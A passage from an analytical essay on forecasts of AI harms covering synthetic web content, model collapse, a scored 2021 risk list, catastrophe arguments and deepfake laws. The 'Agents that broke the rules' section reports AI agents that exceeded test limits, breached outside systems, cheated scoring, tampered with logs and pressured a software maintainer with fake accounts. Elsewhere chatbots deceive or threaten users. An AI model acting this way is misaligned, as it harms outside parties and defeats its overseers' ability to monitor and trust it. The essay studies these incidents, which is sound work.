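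| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | About 9% |
| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles, August 2024 | About 5% |

Much of the variation comes from whether new pages or all pages are counted. If a website has 900 old pages written by people and adds 100 new ones, half of them machine-written, the new pages are 50% synthetic but the whole site is only 5% synthetic. UTS overlooked this difference when it presented Graphite's 52% as the share of all information on the internet.

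It cannot explain why Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages is more than three times Pew's. Both groups sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors and excluded pages with little text, which may account for some of the gap. Their range of 22.9 to 24.4% for the overall estimate assumes their method is sound. The disagreement with Pew suggests the real uncertainty is much greater.

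The two groups do agree that synthetic text is more common on .com pages than on .edu and .gov pages. Pew found it on about 10% of .com pages and roughly 1% of .edu and .gov pages, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

None of these figures measures pollution in Bender's sense. A hair salon's page can count as AI-edited if the owner asks a chatbot to tidy up her opening hours and price list, even if every word is true, while a false page that a person wrote counts as human-written.

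Detectors are also much less useful for judging a single text than for estimating what share of many texts is AI-generated. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof.

### What people actually read

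Most synthetic pages are on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites with PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. Models had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the top-ranked sites, such as Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked sites, which include many small business and personal sites.

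The ranking also gives a rough estimate of exposure. Over the whole period, the top group held about 4% of the pages, but a person who clicked links at random would have spent about 30% of their time there. The estimate is rough because people usually reach pages through search engines and apps. Still, a page that someone reads is probably less likely to be synthetic than a page picked at random from the web.

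The gap between supply and use is clearest in music, where a streaming company can count both. Deezer, a French streaming service, was receiving about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of new uploads, according to headlines cited in *Dream machine* (2026). In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams.

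Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually because somebody had programmed bots to play the tracks so they could collect royalties, which takes money from musicians. If AI tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.3% of all streams. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so people might hear more of them on a service that did neither.

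Synthetic text can do harm even when few people read it. Mitra and colleagues point out that a long, careful article used to be evidence of its author's effort, which gave readers some reason to trust it. Once anyone can produce such an article in seconds, honest authors lose that source of trust too. This harm depends on what readers know about AI as well as on how many fake articles they encounter, so counting pages or streams cannot measure it.

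### How model collapse works

In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models on the output of earlier models can make them worse. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles and had it write a similar amount of new text. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

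They identified several causes. A model may be too simple to represent its training data, and the training process is imperfect. The most important is chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 37%. A new model trained only on those sentences would never mention it, and nothing in later rounds could bring it back.

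Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output varies so little that it barely resembles the original data.

A normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes men's heights, is simple enough to show how quickly variety disappears. It has only two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ², which measures how widely the values are spread. Each round has three steps:

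1. Draw *n* random values from the current distribution.
2. Calculate their average, x̄, and their average squared distance from x̄. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, the mean and variance that would make this sample most probable.
3. Use them as the new distribution and throw the old one away.

The new variance is too small on average, because x̄ comes from the sample itself and fits it better than μ does. In symbols:

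Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − *n*(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages *n*σ². The second averages σ², because the average of *n* values has a variance of σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives an expected new variance of (1 − 1/*n*)σ². After *k* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ times the original.

| Rounds | Expected variance left, *n* = 100 | Expected variance left, *n* = 10,000 |
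|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

If men's heights have a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 7 cm, about one man in 5,600 is taller than two metres. If the mean stayed the same but only 37% of the variance remained, the standard deviation would be about 4.2 cm. Men of ordinary height would look much as before, but only about one man in half a billion would be taller than two metres.

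A few runs with unusually high variance pull up the averages in the table. In a typical run with *n* = 100, only about 13% of the variance would be left after 100 rounds. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* would correct the average but would not prevent the collapse, because a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves the variance 4% lower.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in this procedure tends to zero, but notes that this could happen very slowly in practice because *n* is very large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that real language models may go through only a few rounds.

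Large samples give less protection against model collapse when people prefer typical output. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a simulation with 10,000 values in each round, which would be enough to keep 99% of the variance for 100 rounds if the sampling were unbiased. But the sampling was biased, and the variance collapsed rapidly. People who publish only a chatbot's most conventional answers could have a similar effect.

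### Keeping the original data

In all these examples, each model learns only from the one before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is unrealistic, because people add synthetic text to the web without deleting what was already there. They tested small language models, image generators and models of molecules, either replacing the data in each round or adding the new data to the old. Performance got worse when they replaced the data, but the collapse did not occur when they kept the old data and added to it.

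They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. When each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulate, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and adds about a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many rounds follow.

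Synthetic text will not inevitably ruin later models, contrary to the strongest version of the forecast. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as proven to be inevitable when synthetic data replace all the real data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not dispute that. But developers have little reason to replace all their real data. Common Crawl has been archiving the web since 2008, so anyone can still get billions of pages from before ChatGPT. Those pages contain nothing about later events, though, so developers still need recent writing from people.

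No deployed model is known to have collapsed. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, while the synthetic share of web pages rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1 and an earlier model, after discarding reasoning that led to wrong answers. This filtering is an important difference from the experiments on collapse, in which each model is trained on the previous one's output, including its mistakes.

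Models could score better on tests and still lose variety in style or opinion. But chatbots may sound alike for reasons other than model collapse. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model to give answers people prefer makes its output less varied, even without training on an earlier model's text.

Collapse has been demonstrated in the laboratory since Shumailov and colleagues posted their first results in May 2023, about 26 months after "Stochastic Parrots", but no case has been recorded outside the laboratory. If one appears, it may be in a language with little writing online. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* cites an argument that such languages could suffer earlier and more severely because they are already rare in the training data. Mitra and colleagues cite evidence that low-quality pages are especially likely to be machine-translated into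 these languages. Developers working in them also have far fewer old human-written pages to fall back on.

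## How good the forecasts were and whether their success carries over

People remember the early warnings about deepfakes, AI-generated propaganda and lost freelance work partly because they came true. Judging by these warnings alone will therefore nearly always overstate how well people forecast the harms of AI.

### Why remembered successes prove little

If 1,000 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right. Journalists will want to interview those 31, and hardly anyone will look up what the other 969 predicted.

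Vague warnings cause a different problem, because no event can count against them. A warning that AI "could erode trust" gives no date or size, so any bad year would seem to confirm it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database on an MIT website, collects risks from 74 documents, only twelve of which explicitly define what a risk is. One expert who reviewed the project suggested recording each risk's severity and probability, but its compilers left that for future work.

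People who act on a good warning can also prevent the harm that would have confirmed it. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs, little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. The best clue is that Italy and Russia, which spent far less than the United States, also had few serious failures. This suggests the danger was exaggerated, although both countries used foreign software that others had already repaired.

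Grok allows a rough comparison between image generators with and without safeguards. Other large companies had mostly set theirs to refuse requests to undress real people. When X let its users make such requests, Grok published millions of sexualised images within days. The other companies' refusals had probably been preventing a good deal of harm, even though warnings about mainstream chatbots might have seemed overblown in mid-2025. Few warnings get such a clear test, so a forecaster who claims that a harm failed to appear because people listened may be right but usually cannot prove it.

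### Ten risks labelled in advance

A fairer test scores every item on a complete list written beforehand. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind finished such a list in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They labelled 11 of their 21 risks "observed" and the other 10 "anticipated".

They called a risk "observed" if they considered it a well-documented problem, and "anticipated" if researchers still had to establish how likely it was and when it would be a serious concern. Calling a risk anticipated is a weaker claim than predicting that the harm will happen, so scoring the anticipated risks as forecasts holds the authors to more than they said.

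The labels also do not closely match how well each risk was documented. Weidinger and colleagues labelled as "observed" the risk that models lead users into unethical or illegal acts, but their evidence was a test in which GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour. The test did not show anyone doing wrong on a model's advice. They labelled disinformation "anticipated", although they wrote that part of the risk had "already manifested" in fake submissions to government consultations.

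The DeepMind researchers published a revised list in 2022, still before ChatGPT. According to the table in *The AI risk repository*, it had 20 risks, again with 10 labelled "anticipated". Disinformation was now labelled "observed", while unequal access to the benefits of language models had changed from "observed" to "anticipated". Evidence of a problem does not usually disappear within months, so some of the labels were evidently close calls. The researchers also merged two risks about inferring private or sensitive information, split the one about exploiting users' trust into two, and dropped the one about unethical acts.

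The table below uses the 2021 labels and gives each risk the highest level of documentation that at least one published case or study of a language model supports. A case must have happened outside a laboratory. A company's account of how people misused its product is enough evidence, but an unproven allegation in a lawsuit is not. The harm must match the heading, but the wider consequences need not have followed. The scores are minimums because some misuse never becomes public.

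| Risk labelled "anticipated" in 2021 | Level reached by late 2026 | Still without good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly inferring private facts about someone | Demonstrated capability | Identifiable victims |
| Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Recorded case | How often it happens |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Recorded case | Whether campaigns succeed more often |
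| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Measured prevalence | The extra money victims lose |
| Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Recorded case | The damage AI adds |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Recorded case | How many people it affects |
| Overreliance on humanlike chatbots | Measured prevalence | The damage to users' health or judgement |
| Exploiting users' trust | Recorded case | How often it happens |
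| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Measured effect, on some jobs | Inequality across the economy |
| Undermining creative work | Measured effect, on freelance writers | Salaried creative staff |

The forecast that models would infer private information scores lowest. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 ordinary comments by Reddit users and asked it to guess facts such as where they lived. One user had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. The model's first guesses were right about 85% of the time. The experiment showed that the model could infer such facts, but it did not identify anyone who had been harmed by this kind of guess.

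Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported several of the recorded cases. In August 2025 it said that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to work out from the stolen files how much each could be made to pay. In November it said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. On censorship, TechCrunch described in March 2025 a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, including a complaint about corrupt police officers. The texts were for a language model to check for politically sensitive material.

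The clearest case of exploited trust is the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Meta chatbot had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries.

For fraud, researchers examined malicious emails caught by the security company Barracuda. They estimated that by April 2025 a language model had written about 14% of the messages in which a scammer posed as a colleague or business partner. The estimate relied on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes, and covered only one company's customers. For overreliance, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

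The two highest scores rest on the studies of payrolls and freelance websites. The score for jobs is the most generous in the table. Employment fell among young people in occupations exposed to AI, but economists still disagree about how much of the fall had other causes.

Within about five years, nine of the ten anticipated risks had at least a recorded case. Four had at least a measured prevalence, and two had a measured effect. The 2022 labels would give much the same result, with unequal access replacing disinformation.

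### How impressive is nine out of ten?

The score is less impressive than it looks because the headings are broad. Someone who knew nothing about language models could have guessed that swindlers, spies and propagandists would soon use them for whatever they already did with text. That guess would have predicted most of the recorded cases. Its success supports forecasts that people will use a new tool for existing abuses if it makes them easier, but making the guess did not require unusual insight.

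The more detailed expectations did worse. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that future tools might write "functional simple computer code" with less and less human help. By 2026 models could carry out long attacks on real computer systems, so the forecast was in the right direction but far too modest. Weidinger and colleagues also cited a projection by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that demand for translators would grow rapidly, partly because translation software was limited. Demand for translation on freelance websites has since dropped.

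Early forecasters were more accurate about employment as a whole. They thought widespread job losses were fairly unlikely in the short to medium term and saw a growing gap between good and bad jobs as the greater danger. Nobody has yet shown that language models have widened that gap across an economy.

The list also left out two of the best-documented harms of generative AI, the treatment of data labellers and sexual deepfakes, because its authors had excluded training and models that combine text with pictures. Because of these limits, which the authors had stated, the score of nine out of ten covers only part of what people were worried about.

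Another gap in the 2022 list matters more for the dispute about catastrophe. Although the list scored well, it included almost nothing about the kind of risk on which the two camps disagree. *The AI risk repository* tried to sort 100 risks from the literature into the list's categories, and those that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. It had to add a new category for them, which includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, a risk mentioned in 49% of its 74 documents.

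### Forecasts of harm and judgements of ability

A person who correctly predicts a technology's harms can still misjudge its capabilities. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". It failed to answer correctly, and they argued that no model that learns only from text could solve the problem. Within months OpenAI published GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. In 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" repeated their broader claim that a model can't learn meaning from text alone.

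Models have become much more capable since then. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

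Bender has replied to such criticism by saying that the claim about language models and meaning was never an empirical hypothesis. She and Koller had defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey about something outside language. Under that definition, a system trained only on words has no access to meaning, however well it performs, even if it proves a theorem. A defender can add that current models learn from much more than text.

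The reply is fair as far as the definition goes, but the prediction about arithmetic was empirical, and it was wrong. If no performance could refute the claim that models do not understand, then nobody can use that claim to predict what models will be able to do, or to argue that a future system will be too limited to be dangerous.

The forecasts of harm mostly did not depend on whether models understand language. Models repeat stereotypes because their training text contains them, whether or not they understand that text. Of the ten anticipated risks, only overreliance consists mainly of trusting a system that is worse than it seems. The other nine become more serious as models improve. For example, a model has to be good at inference to reveal people's secrets that way, and it has to write good copy before copywriters lose clients to it. Weidinger and colleagues recognised this and suggested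 asking whether some uses, such as surveillance, might do harm precisely when the system is highly accurate.

The main exception is the warning that models would state falsehoods by mistake, which rested on a judgement of what training on text could achieve. The errors did occur, but the warning was too pessimistic about how far developers could reduce them.

Underestimating the technology's abilities does not undermine most of the critics' harm forecasts, and it suggests that some were too mild. It does more to weaken their case against catastrophe forecasts, because people who call those forecasts fantasy usually assume there are things the technology will never do.

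### Agents that broke the rules

The most important new evidence since 2021 on Carlsmith's forecast about power-seeking AI concerns agents.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings put the number of agents that used the board at about 1,200. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried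 to tamper with logs.

The other case came to light in Britain the same month, when the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe episode, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says this did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model exceeded the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models.

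Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to test one innocent explanation, that the model thought it was playing a game. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less frequent behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

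This happened in nine of the 43 British runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found only four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a good estimate of the danger, because the British runs gave the model an unusual combination of freedom and incentive, while in most of the 481 million transcripts Claude presumably had no chance to reach an outside system. A useful rate would divide the number of break-ins by the number of occasions on which a model could have broken in.

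The four cases are also weaker evidence of bad intentions than the British one, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, and a configuration error had made this false. But they show how easily people can miss such events. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed the transcripts. Richards and colleagues, who think people would see a catastrophe coming, were writing about much larger events, such as automating a country's mines and factories. Still, the delay is a reason to doubt that people will always notice smaller warnings in time.

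### The four tests in late 2026

The mechanism in the catastrophe forecast is now much better supported. Carlsmith had to imagine a system breaking into other computers to pursue a faulty aim, but in 2026 agents broke into other people's computers for the sake of a test. According to Wijk and colleagues, their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, a narrow aim like those in Carlsmith's examples. But the agents did not try to gain lasting power, and nobody has shown that their aims would have persisted after the test.

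The motive to build such systems was already strong and still is. Precedent is still the weakest point. The closest older example may be the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself between computers far faster than its author had intended and disrupted roughly 6,000 of them. Engineers cleaned it up within days, so it is as good a precedent for regaining control of software as for losing it.

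The evidence for precursors has changed most since 2021, when it came from simulated hide-and-seek and a boat-racing game. The recorded incidents of 2026 involved real companies and a real programmer. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) goes further, calling the episode "exactly what has been predicted".

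That claim deserves the same suspicion as DAIR's claim that many of the harms in "Stochastic Parrots" have occurred. Carlsmith had described something similar five years earlier, which counts in its favour, but he offered it as an illustration and gave no date. Nobody has yet listed everything that people who worried about catastrophe expected to see by 2026 and checked how much of it happened. Without that check, it is easier to remember the predictions that came true than the ones that didn't.

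The incidents also fell far short of the trillion dollars of damage and the permanent loss of human power in Carlsmith's argument. In 2026 people discovered what the agents had done, stopped it and published reports. The agents ran on the computers of their developers, who could switch them off. The agents also did not all behave the same way. A passage quoted by a reader of the METR report's version on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

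Investigators still do not know whether these agents would have gone further under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants future inquiries to answer, along with whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. A flaw that developers can trace to one training run and remove would be far less worrying than one that returns with each new model. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the same LessWrong reader complained that the company's terms were extremely restrictive.

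AISI later repeated the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their responses more often described it as a test. The models may have become safer or better at recognising a test. Carlsmith warned of this ambiguity in 2021.

### The sceptical case

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) gives the fullest recent statement of the sceptics' position. It examines the classic argument that AI could lead to human extinction, which the mathematician I. J. Good began in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. In this argument, an AI system improves itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, the resulting system far exceeds human intelligence, and its goals turn out to be fatal to us. El Louadi checks each step against the record and finds that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness,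 or a lethal flaw in a system's goals that resisted correction.

Some of his evidence is weak. He points out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But a model that answers about 90% of the questions correctly cannot gain another 16 points. He also wrote that people, not models, had supplied every major advance in design from 2023 to 2025, but models have contributed much more to research since.

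El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But those years count against Good's theory only if it implied that an explosion should have happened by now. Good was describing what would follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines. Nobody had such a machine in 1970 or 2010, so those decades would have looked the same whether he was right or wrong. The next few years will be a much better test.

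He also applies a looser standard to the harms he considers real. He classes the displacement of workers as documented, but the figure he cites, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast.

El Louadi's main point nevertheless holds after the incidents of 2026. They weaken his claim about strategic awareness, since agents that coordinate an attack for days and tamper with logs are doing something rather like strategy. But they involved neither a runaway cycle of self-improvement nor a system that people tried and failed to stop. The forecast that agents will do serious damage against their developers' wishes now has decent support on three of the four tests. The forecast of extinction depends on several further steps, and there are still no precursors for the last of them.

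### Does success carry over?

The success of the harm forecasts is little evidence that forecasts of unprecedented events will also be right. Mostly different people made the two kinds of forecast, and they used different methods. The harm forecasts did well because they predicted that people would commit existing abuses with a cheaper tool, and that method cannot be used to predict an event with no precedent.

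Fewer of the forecasts are also supported when the standard of evidence is stricter. Nine of the ten anticipated risks reached a recorded case, but only two reached a measured effect. A catastrophe forecast predicts an enormous effect. If it follows the same pattern, people should expect more incidents like those of 2026, but those incidents alone would not make a catastrophe likely.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the probability of the new evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if catastrophe is not coming. Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Swindlers and propagandists would have used language models in either case, so the critics' nine successes multiply the odds by about one and leave the estimate at about 5%. Agents that break out of their tests are more likely if AI is hard to control. If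 they were twice as likely in that case, a figure chosen only for illustration, the odds would become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%.

The critics' success does not strengthen their dismissal of catastrophe either. They correctly predicted what people would do with language models, but the dismissal depends largely on predicting what the models will be able to do, and several of the critics have been wrong about that.

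## What waiting costs and what evidence should trigger action

An official who receives a warning has to choose between acting now and waiting for documentation. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen, *L* the loss people would suffer before anyone documented it, *s* the share of that loss that early action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting early. Early action is worthwhile when:

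*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *L* is £100 million and *s* is 0.4. The expected saving is £12 million, so the official should pass a disclosure rule that costs £5 million and reject a ban that costs £20 million and works equally well. Dividing *C* by *L* × *s* gives the break-even probability, which is 12.5% for the disclosure rule and 50% for the ban. An official who can only say that *p* is between 20% and 40% can still decide on both.

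The strict documented-harm rule amounts to treating the probability of harm, *p*, as zero until somebody records the harm. The expected saving from a restriction is then also zero, however large the loss, so even a restriction that costs £1 isn't worth it. People who defend the rule only because they distrust officials' estimates of *p* end up with the same policy.

*L* is larger the more documentation the official would otherwise wait for. Suppose the harm would cost £20 million a year, and that a recorded case would be available after one year and a measured prevalence after five. If she would act on a recorded case, *L* is only £20 million. Acting early would then save an expected £2.4 million, which is too little to justify passing even the disclosure rule now. If she would wait for a measured prevalence, *L* is £100 million and she should pass the rule now.

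The formula is little help when nobody can estimate *p*. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's. If the break-even probability for a restriction lay between the two, the formula would favour acting on the experts' estimate but waiting on the superforecasters'. An enormous *L* adds to the problem, because the formula then justifies almost any restriction at any probability above zero. The sign of *s* is also disputed, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk.

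### Deepfake laws, early and late

American legislators passed laws on deepfakes at very different times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Law | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Makes it a crime to create a deepfake video to harm a candidate or influence an election, and publish it within 30 days of the vote |
| California, 2019 | Forbids deliberately deceptive images, sound or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless labelled |
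| Virginia, 2019 | Extends an existing crime of maliciously spreading nude images to fakes of recognisable people |
| California, 2024 (two laws) | One requires large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report; the other allows lawsuits against people who share them, but exempts labelled satire |
| United States, 2025 (Take It Down Act) | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |

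Texas and California passed deepfake laws in 2019 based largely on a forecast, four years before the fake recording in Slovakia's election. Virginia already had recorded cases of sexual deepfakes when it passed its law. None of the three laws has led to a prosecution as well known as the first federal ones, so it is hard to tell whether they deterred anyone.

The Texas law also shows how an early law can fail to cover the harms that follow. Its definition, quoted in National Law Review (2024), covers only a "video" made to deceive. The Slovak recording and the imitation of President Biden's voice in New Hampshire were both audio only, so a law with that wording would not have covered them, though California's wording did include sound.

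The main court rulings concern related laws. Texas prosecutors accused John Stafford, a Democratic activist, of sending text messages in the names of Republican candidates. They relied on another subsection of the deepfake statute, which made it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message. Stafford argued that this subsection restricted core political speech and was not narrowly tailored, and the state's highest criminal court found it unconstitutional, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment*. The ruling did not cover the deepfake offence, but a defendant could challenge that offence with the same argument.

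In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both of California's 2024 laws. Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that he found the duty to remove deepfakes conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for what users post. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the other law violated free speech. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but he thought it could have done so less restrictively. California already had five more years of evidence than in 2019, and more evidence that deepfakes were dangerous would probably not have saved either law, because the state lost over the remedies it chose.

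Congress acted much later on sexual deepfakes. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, more than seven years after the first recorded cases. By then, almost every state had passed some law on deepfakes, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. A lack of evidence cannot explain the whole delay, because Deeptrace had counted thousands of sexual deepfake videos in 2019. Beck traces the pressure on Congress to reports in October 2023 that high school students were making fake nudes of classmates, and to testimony from victims such as Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate did this to her. If legislators are likely to hesitate for years after the evidence is available, *L* should also include the losses from those years.

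### Federal enforcement so far

The criminal ban took effect immediately. To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the adult is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated sexual images. In September, a judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). Most of that sentence must reflect his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and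 producing child abuse material, because the Act's own penalties are much shorter. Still, Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, so the federal ban filled a gap there.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged two more men, whose fake images of famous women had drawn millions of views, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that the following month the government seized two websites that had published hundreds of thousands of pornographic deepfakes. Beck thinks the Act is useful against prolific offenders like these, but doubts it will do as much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures.

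Platforms had a year to prepare for their part of the Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to give people a way to request removal, and to delete the reported image and any known identical copies (FTC, 2026). Later that week the FTC sent letters warning 12 "nudify" services that they appeared to be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The letters were not formal findings. In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that ignored requests (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, FTC, 2026). By then, the only enforcement it was known to have taken against platforms was to issue warnings.

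Free-speech advocates told legislators that people could misuse the 48-hour limit to censor lawful material, since a platform with little time to check a complaint will often find it safer to delete the picture. Removal on request also works poorly against a tool that publishes images as fast as Grok did, because a victim must find a picture before she can report it. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably would not have applied to many of Grok's bikini pictures.

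Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, wrote that people should shun such apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". If he is right, Minnesota wrote a bad law despite ample documentation of the harm.

Of these, Virginia's law is the best model of early action. It extended an existing crime to cover fake images, so it restricted very little that anyone had a good reason to do, and *C* was low. The election laws restricted political speech, where a mistake does more damage and courts are much stricter.

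### Evidence that nobody has collected

A government that waits for evidence depends on what researchers and companies choose to study and publish. Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure. For example, a developer can easily notice that a language model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. The model may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms, which is much harder to detect. Consistent with this argument, economists soon measured freelancers' losses but not the damage to victims of sexual deepfakes.

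The evidence is also biased toward harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on every launch would still complete nine in a row 63% of the time.

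Companies keep some of the most useful evidence to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording problems at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone win a lawsuit against the company.

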